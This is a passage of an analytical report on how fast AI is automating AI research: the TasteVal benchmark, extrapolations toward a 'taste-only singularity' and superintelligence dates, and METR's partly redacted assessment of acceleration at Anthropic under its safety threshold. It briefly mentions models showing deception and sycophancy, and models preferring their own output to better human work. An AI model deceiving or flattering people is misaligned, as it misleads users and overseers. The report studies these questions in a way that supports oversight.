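The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours, then directed the same coder as the AI models, with the same budget. They couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each of the 20 AI models made six attempts per task, and its average result was compared with that baseline.

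Dividing the work between two AIs could have worsened the models' results, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its result hardly changed.

### The TasteVal multiplier

The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a compute multiplier, but AI companies use that term for improvements to algorithms, so I call it the TasteVal multiplier:

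TasteVal multiplier = GPU hours the best expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

Suppose the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours, and a model first reaches that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

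This method doesn't work for models far from the human level, because a very weak model may never reach even the expert's first score and a very strong one gets no credit for exceeding the expert's last. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into human units. They also report final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

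| Researcher | TasteVal multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
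| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval is entirely above the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. The errors mostly shift all the models' estimates in the same direction, so the trend is more certain than any single estimate.

The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), a rate of 16-fold a year. This break in the trend remains in most of the statistical checks that Jaffe and Sherburn tried, including dropping the two newest models. Final scores show no significant break and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

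AI is also much cheaper than human experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, against $9,123 for an expert. Spending some of the savings on more reasoning could improve results. Opus 5.0's multiplier rises from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by a further factor of about 1.4 and its cost by 53%, though the efficiency gain could be due to chance. If this holds up, a company short of compute for experiments could partly compensate by using more compute for inference.

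### Why speed can accelerate when final quality doesn't

Models can reach a given score ever faster without their final scores rising sharply, because progress on these tasks slows down as an attempt goes on. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score, so that an expert has 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model twice as efficient as the expert would reach 1.0 after 20 hours but only 1.1 after 40. A model 16 times as efficient would reach 1.4 after 40 hours.

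In the newest results, the multiplier rose 2.7-fold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 and the final score rose by 0.13, close to the 0.15 that the example predicts.

The same effect may explain part of the sudden acceleration. The final score rose by 0.31 both from o1 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.8, but the multiplier rose 1.7-fold over the first period and tripled over the second. Experts improve quickly early in an attempt, so a model that matches their early progress saves them little time. Later, the same gain in score would take an expert many more hours. Steady gains in the final score can therefore produce accelerating gains in the multiplier once models near the level where experts slow down. Consistent with this, the recent doubling time is longer if all attempts stop earlier, although it stays within the original margin of error for cutoffs of 10 hours or more.

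The saving in compute is still real, and it matters to companies because they care how many chip-hours a given improvement takes. But the three-month doubling time depends partly on how quickly returns diminish on these eight tasks, and nobody knows whether they diminish as quickly in a frontier company's research.

### What the trend does to two forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two forecasting models to see how much it would matter. They call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Both models relate taste to general capability, so the relevant trend is how the multiplier grows with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, compared with every 15.7 points before.

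In the AI Futures Model, Daniel Kokotajlo's August settings imply that taste doubles about every 8 points. Changing the 8 to 4.6 raises the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps research accelerating (a "taste-only singularity") from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that it arrives before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%.

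In the other model, by Cunningham and colleagues, progress sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. They had estimated at most 9% and left taste for later work. Better taste doubles the value of experiment compute every 4.6 points, or about 15% per point, so it could meet nearly the whole requirement if experiments took the whole research budget and AI directed all of them. If part of the budget goes to AI researchers instead, whether progress sustains itself also depends on how much research gains from better AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn find that in a fully automated company, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for that gain.

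If people still receive a third of research spending, however, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, it doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range. Companies today seem to be well outside those limits. By the earlier estimates, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, and experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which would be about 60% of all spending.

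### Testing the assumptions

Both substitutions assume that the recent trend continues, that it applies to research inside AI companies, and that a better multiplier helps research as much as it does in the forecasting model. The AI Futures Model calculation also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure improve just as fast. The calculation for the other model counts experimental taste twice if the researchers' quality that Cunningham and colleagues already count includes it.

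The trend since December is uneven and rests on less than a year of models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.2 has 153.5. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the TasteVal multiplier doubled about every 8 ECI points, as Kokotajlo had already assumed. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, it doubled about every 3. A forecaster looking at OpenAI's models before GPT-6 would have had no reason to change the setting.

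The AI Futures Model result also depends on how better taste is assumed to affect research. As explained earlier, doubling taste doubles research effort in that model. If better taste only saves experiment compute, which is all that TasteVal measures, doubling it makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. The table compares these two assumptions for a company with fixed training compute. The rough calculation behind it scales Kokotajlo's August value of m (the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles) and keeps the December median for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

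| ECI points per doubling of the multiplier | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if research becomes 2 times as fast | If research becomes 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (lower end of the 95% interval) | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 4.6 (central estimate) | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 8.8 (upper end) | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| 15.7 (trend before December 2025) | 1.5 | 4.8 |

A figure below 1 means a taste-only singularity. On the first reading, the whole interval for the new trend is below 1, while on the second, the central estimate is only just below it. The first reading becomes more reasonable as automation advances, because experiments take up most of the time when coding takes almost none. Even so, the jump to 88% is closer to an upper estimate than to a central one.

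TasteVal provides a little evidence on whether the trend applies to less tidy research. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all interim scores in the "messy" versions of four tasks mentioned earlier. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these versions, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though both falls could be chance. The experts never tried the messy versions, and hiding the score would probably have slowed them down too, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 compares with them.

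The comparison between the two models is more useful for forecasting. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the models could see their score and about 9 times when they couldn't. Hiding the score lowered efficiency but apparently didn't slow the improvement from one model to the next. In nearly every messy attempt, the models built their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0 often tested on public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden set. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the final score poorly.

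These versions are still far from frontier research because somebody else has chosen the problem, the work needs only one chip, and a correct score exists even though the researcher can't see it. TasteVal also measures experiments done one after another, while companies run many at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI's advantage is probably growing faster in parallel experiments than in sequential ones, which would mean their estimated doubling time is too long.

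### Judgement when nobody can compute a score

The assumption that problem choice improves as fast as experimental taste looks weakest. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested something closer to problem choice with TASTE. In this test, a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models, including Opus 5, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though TasteVal's central estimate put Opus 5 above the best experts.

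Strong general abilities didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although it was among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so TASTE could easily miss a slow improvement.

Part of the gap arises because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered the question that prompted them, although both they and the researchers had been told not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this mistake matters less. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so better instructions or training might quickly close some of the gap.

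The human preferences used as the standard are also shaky. They all came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues limited the data to confident judgements that separated the two proposals by at least two points out of five. The most common causes of disagreement were different expectations about whether a technique would work and different views of what matters.

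A reader of the online summary by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair, but a more serious problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. TASTE shows that AI can't yet stand in for these researchers' opinions, but not that it would choose worse projects.

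An earlier test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, December 2025), used citations as the stand-in for quality instead. Models had to predict which papers would gain citations faster. They did badly, but the developers suspected that citations were a poor measure of taste.

Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work rather than on proxy tasks. In an October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

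A month later, Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

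That last weakness matters for automation. On TasteVal, a model that settles for a mediocre first attempt soon sees a mediocre score and tries again, whereas on Epoch's tasks it has to notice the problem itself. But Epoch's tasks differ in other ways too. They also involve writing and presentation, and work can meet most of the requirements and still fall short of the standard. So we can't tell from the results how much of the shortfall is due to research taste.

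### Shallow and deep optimisation

AI chooses research approaches much better when it can test them. In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The methods also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test with longer conversations, so they weren't just tricks for raising one score.

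TASTE and this study both come from researchers who work on AI safety, which makes the contrast between their results informative. AI agents could find better methods than those experienced researchers suggested, but models could barely predict which proposals researchers would prefer. The agents probably succeeded largely because they could try many ideas and keep the best. That takes good experimental taste, but an agent doesn't need to recognise the best idea in advance if each test takes few resources.

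In its work on optimisation, METR examines how far this approach can go. Shallow optimisation means adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Moderate optimisation adapts a known technique to a new problem, and deep optimisation needs a new idea.

In METR's apple-picking model, described earlier, an agent can improve by picking the low apples faster or by reaching higher branches. Both raise the TasteVal multiplier, but an agent that only gets faster will eventually stop improving its final score, because it will have picked everything within reach well before its 40 hours are up. Newer AI models are reaching somewhat higher. After 30 hours of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first solution.

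The solutions show the same change. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature. Most submissions from attempts less than half as efficient as the best expert's were tuned versions of existing recipes, while most above that level combined several published components. Submissions that changed the structure of a component were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 540 submissions contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

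The experts' submissions were 20% tuned recipes, 72% combinations and 8% modifications. So on these tasks, AI has caught up with people at moderate optimisation, which is mostly what people did. If further gains on TasteVal require deep optimisation, the three-month doubling could end, though there is no sign of that in the data so far.

In the NanoGPT test described earlier, agents progressed cheaply at first and then levelled off, while people kept improving for longer. METR defines the agents' expenditure horizon as the budget at which people overtake them. An April 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* classified the contributions of people and agents to the public contest to train NanoGPT faster. Its aim was to see what such contests can show about AI's effect on research.

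On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot results against cost, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money throughout, so it had no measurable horizon. They also found no clear sign that the experts would overtake it with more computing time. This is consistent with the NanoGPT result, because people have been improving NanoGPT training for years and have already found most of the easy improvements, whereas TasteVal's tasks were new to everyone. Frontier companies have both kinds of problem, since easy improvements are plentiful in a new training method and become scarce as it matures.

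### Which parts of taste the tests cover

Of the four decisions described earlier, experiment design has by far the best evidence. TasteVal measures it by actual results and compares AI with strong experts, but only on experiments small enough to run on one chip.

TasteVal doesn't test interpretation separately, but the transcripts suggest that it lags behind other parts of research taste. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was noise, and it often changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. Models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Improvement has been slow and steady, and on the current trend models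 would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This is much slower than doubling every three months, which suggests that the multiplier's recent rise doesn't come mainly from models getting better at predicting results.

There is some evidence on when models give up on experiments. Experts cancelled 11% of the experiments they proposed, while Opus 5.5 cancelled 7% and GPT-6 Astra fewer than 1%. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled only when the code had gone wrong. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking cancelled 15%, and often wrote down in advance what result would make it give up. No test covers abandoning a project after three disappointing months, which is a much harder decision than cancelling a run that takes a few hours.

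So far, AI's choice of research problems can be checked only against people's opinions. TASTE measures whether AI agrees with researchers about proposals that nobody has tried, and Epoch's staff judge finished work, which also depends on other skills. Measuring problem choice the way TasteVal measures design would require giving AI and people the same budget, letting each choose what to work on, and waiting to see whose projects succeed. Until someone does this, the AI Futures Model's taste parameter combines a measured rate of improvement for one part of taste with a guess that the rest improves as quickly.

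## Evidence of speed-up inside AI companies

TasteVal measures how well AI designs small experiments, but a company's progress also depends on its chips, its staff and the work AI still can't do. Checking whether AI speeds up the company as a whole requires internal records, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR see many of its own.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026. According to a summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or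 unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but accepts free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

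Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the faster pace, but hardly any of the evidence for its cause. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, other key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this material might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

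### From benchmark scores to a pace

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment that redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year. Since the slope has doubled, the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues found that 6.5 ECI points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If the same is true of AECI points, effective compute at Anthropic used to grow about 10-fold a year and now grows almost 90-fold, because doubling the slope of a logarithmic index squares the yearly growth factor. With training compute growing 4.5-fold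 a year throughout, the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency would have risen from 2.3-fold to 19-fold.

That would be an enormous change, and Anthropic could confirm or refute it by publishing its estimates of algorithmic progress. Until it does, part of the rise in AECI could have another explanation. For example, models may have improved more on the kinds of task in the index than on other tasks. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the index's benchmarks, which makes the index less reliable.

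The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analyses the data, and reasonable alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. One choice is which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise rose at the same pace. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a one-off jump does not make later growth faster.

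When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### From a faster pace to its cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That leaves better algorithms and data, which could come from AI's help, more staff, more compute for experiments or an unusually productive new method. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mostly to AI are redacted.

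If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues infer. If it accounts for half, the factor is 1.45.

The 80% applies only to the present. METR thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic's coding data support this view. Kwa reports how much code each contributor produced compared with the years before 2025. The table converts this into serial uplift, assuming that coding used to take half the time and that σ = 1. It then converts the uplift into a progress multiplier with Redwood Research's formula.

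| Quarter | Code per contributor | Serial uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.5 |

On these figures, AI's help with coding explains about a fifth of the acceleration at the end of 2025 and more than half by the second quarter of 2026. All three rows are probably too high, because some of the extra code is padding or has little value, though they also leave out any help AI gives with other work. If AI's contribution grew this gradually while the overall pace nearly doubled at once, something else must have caused much of the early acceleration and then faded. Alternatively, there may be too few models to tell whether the pace rose suddenly or gradually.

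That early push may have come from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through problems step by step. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of OpenAI's ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic might have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four industry-wide measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

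This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Other companies' models had already started improving faster during the baseline period, so their acceleration afterwards was smaller. METR lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason it could be overestimating the acceleration.

One weakness of the theory is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed. For the theory to hold, Anthropic would have to have scaled up this training later. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule that out, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reasoning without making the total grow faster. But METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration.

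More data will help distinguish the two explanations. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's slope should stay the same or flatten. If AI's help is the cause, the slope should steepen as models improve, unless ideas get harder to find just as fast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

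### Anthropic's threshold and its own claims

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, to meet this threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

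Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central figures are close enough to 2 to be consistent with either view. METR's baseline period runs to October 2025, by which time AI was already helping somewhat, so Anthropic's pace may be more than 1.9 times what it was before AI helped. But if progress in the baseline period was unusually slow for other reasons, the speed-up over Anthropic's normal pace is smaller.

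In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

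The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out alongside the November assessment. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in emphasis. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more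 informative. The errors in these estimates are so large that the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little to a forecast, but it can determine whether a company has to say that it has met its own threshold.

### Six ways to measure labour uplift

If AI has sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more. Direct measurements of the speed-up in researchers' work range from about 1-fold to 12-fold.

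| Method | Where and when | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls | Anthropic, October 2026 | Up to 12 |
| Survey of engineers and researchers | Several organisations, early 2026 | 3 in speed, 1.4 to 2 in value |
| Code output, converted to serial uplift | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Share of tasks AI completes alone, converted with Amdahl's law | OpenAI, November 2026 | About 1.9 |
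| Trade-off survey | OpenAI, November 2026 | About 1.3, compared with using GPT-5.2 |
| Controlled trial | Open-source developers, late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2 |

In the polls, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions on Slack, a workplace chat service, to report how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treats the answers as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive probably wouldn't say they are 1,100% more productive. Tadepalli also spent eight hours writing a review of METR's report that might have taken a full working week without AI. That would be a fivefold speed-up, but only on one short piece of work that suited AI.

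In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. If Anthropic's polls overstate value by the same proportion, the figure of 12 falls to between 6 and 8. In METR's first controlled trial, developers also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, because they thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Correcting for that as well lowers the figure to between 4 and 6. This estimate is crude because both corrections come from people with weaker AI and smaller speed-ups, and the exaggeration could be larger at Anthropic.

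In a METR trial with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were randomly allowed to use AI than on tasks where it was forbidden (95% interval 2% to 39%). The result is now of historical interest because the models were much weaker. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but the intervals for both estimates include a slowdown.

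METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would speed up most. Some participants also worked on other things while their agents ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably higher than the trial's estimate.

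Measuring code output avoids the problems of both self-reports and refusals. METR lists Kwa's note as *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The title refers to the reason σ hardly mattered in the earlier calculation, which is that its effect almost vanishes when output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The estimate still depends on the assumption that coding took about half of people's time, a figure Kwa got by asking around.

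Companies also report how much work AI can do alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If these tasks were typical of all research and failures took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.9. The same calculation would give only 1.35 for Anthropic, where AI does 26% of R&D work with little supervision. Checking and failed attempts lower the true speed-up, while AI's help with tasks that people still lead raises it. Anthropic's staff get much of their help on tasks they still lead, which is one reason the company's automation figure can look so low beside its polls.

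OpenAI's trade-off survey asked about compute as well as headcount. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. With Redwood Research's exponents, that implies a serial uplift of 1.34, close to the 1.29 implied by giving up 40% of headcount. This agreement is reassuring, but both estimates leave out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. Researchers may also be reluctant to call a large share of their colleagues expendable, which would bias the headcount answer downwards.

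The measurements conflict less than the range from 1 to 12 suggests. Much of the gap comes from comparing different years, models and baselines, and from counting extra work that people value little. Most of this evidence fits a serial uplift of between 2 and 6 for a researcher at Anthropic in late 2026, compared with having no AI. That range is too wide to confirm METR's conclusion about the cause of the acceleration.

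### Did AI cause most of the acceleration?

Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings at first, then raised two objections to crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The first is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend would predict, Redwood Research's formula implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. METR attributes 80% of the 0.9 increase in speed to AI, which leaves about 0.18 for everything else, less than the 0.24 that the extra experiment compute would add.

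The table shows how much serial uplift would be needed to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, ignoring the depletion of easy ideas.

| Experiment compute compared with its earlier trend | Serial uplift needed |
|---|---|
| On trend | 4.7 |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 |
| 2 times | 2.7 |
| 4 times | 1.5 |

If experiment compute is at twice its trend, the required uplift is close to Kwa's central guess of 2.5. If it is at four times its trend, the required uplift is about 1.55, which is Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview. So a forecaster who doesn't know how much experiment compute Anthropic has can't tell whether AI's effect is large or small.

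Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that experiment compute grew faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. Anthropic could probably afford them, since Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

METR saw far more of Anthropic's data than Tadepalli did and may have taken experiment compute into account, but the redactions make this impossible to check. AI would also have indirectly caused the acceleration from added compute if Anthropic bought or moved chips because AI had made its researchers faster. This indirect effect is relevant to estimating how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI. It doesn't help much with forecasting, because a company can't keep raising experiment compute above its trend for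 long, and Anthropic's own threshold excludes acceleration that comes from more compute.

The second objection, as described earlier, is that a sevenfold serial uplift implies trade-offs nobody would accept. Tadepalli had first used that uplift to explain the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. At that level, Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than losing its AI models. Tadepalli considers the 1.3-fold uplift from OpenAI's survey more realistic, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.1-fold, but expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

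But the same test also casts doubt on much smaller uplifts. Under the same assumptions, a company with a serial uplift of only 2 should be willing to lose three-quarters of its staff to keep its AI, which many people would also find absurd. Either AI's uplift is below 2 even at Anthropic, or the square-root rule fails for cuts this deep. For the reasons given earlier, the second explanation is at least as likely as the first.

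Cotra's calculation supports the other side. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the uplift needed by now is about 10, close to the 12 in the staff polls. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the polls probably exaggerate and Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused the doubling and that experiment compute stayed on trend, both of which are disputed. Some of Anthropic's acceleration almost certainly comes from AI, since every method that covers the company's current models finds a real uplift, but the public evidence doesn't establish that AI accounts for as much as 80% of it.

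### Google DeepMind and public discoveries

Google DeepMind has caught up, and Tadepalli takes this as evidence that uplift from AI doesn't now decide which company leads. If it did, the company with the best internal models should be pulling away. The catch-up doesn't show that uplift is small, because a company can also catch up by using more compute or adopting its rivals' ideas. Google DeepMind published results on how well its models automate research in the Gemini 4 safety report, and Tadepalli thinks they look closer to OpenAI's results than to METR's picture of Anthropic.

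Google DeepMind has also directly measured how one AI discovery affected its own work. In 2025 its AlphaEvolve system found a way to speed up a key step in Gemini's calculations by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because that step took up a small part of training. OpenAI reports a larger gain from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Companies choose which successes to announce, so these examples can't show how fast such gains are accumulating.

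METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. By August 2026, reports of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The project behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 36 vulnerabilities between January and late June, up from 9 in all of 2025. Mathematical discovery had probably accelerated too, though METR found this hard to measure. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which strengthens the evidence for acceleration in mathematics.

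The results for algorithms, the closest of the three to AI research, were different. METR examined seven long-running records, including the fastest training of NanoGPT, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial optimisation program. None showed a clear acceleration. AI contributed five improvements to the NanoGPT record, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress. METR calls this somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported AI advancing the state of the art on a series of optimisation problems at very little cost.

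Secrecy is one possible explanation, since companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves. They also have stronger models than the public does, and Anthropic limits how much its public models help with developing frontier AI. Spending may matter too, because companies and security teams have put far more money into finding vulnerabilities with AI than anyone has put into improving Stockfish. The public records are therefore compatible with a large acceleration inside Anthropic, but they are evidence against the idea that access to good AI models is enough to speed up algorithmic progress everywhere.

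## From measured speed-up to a date

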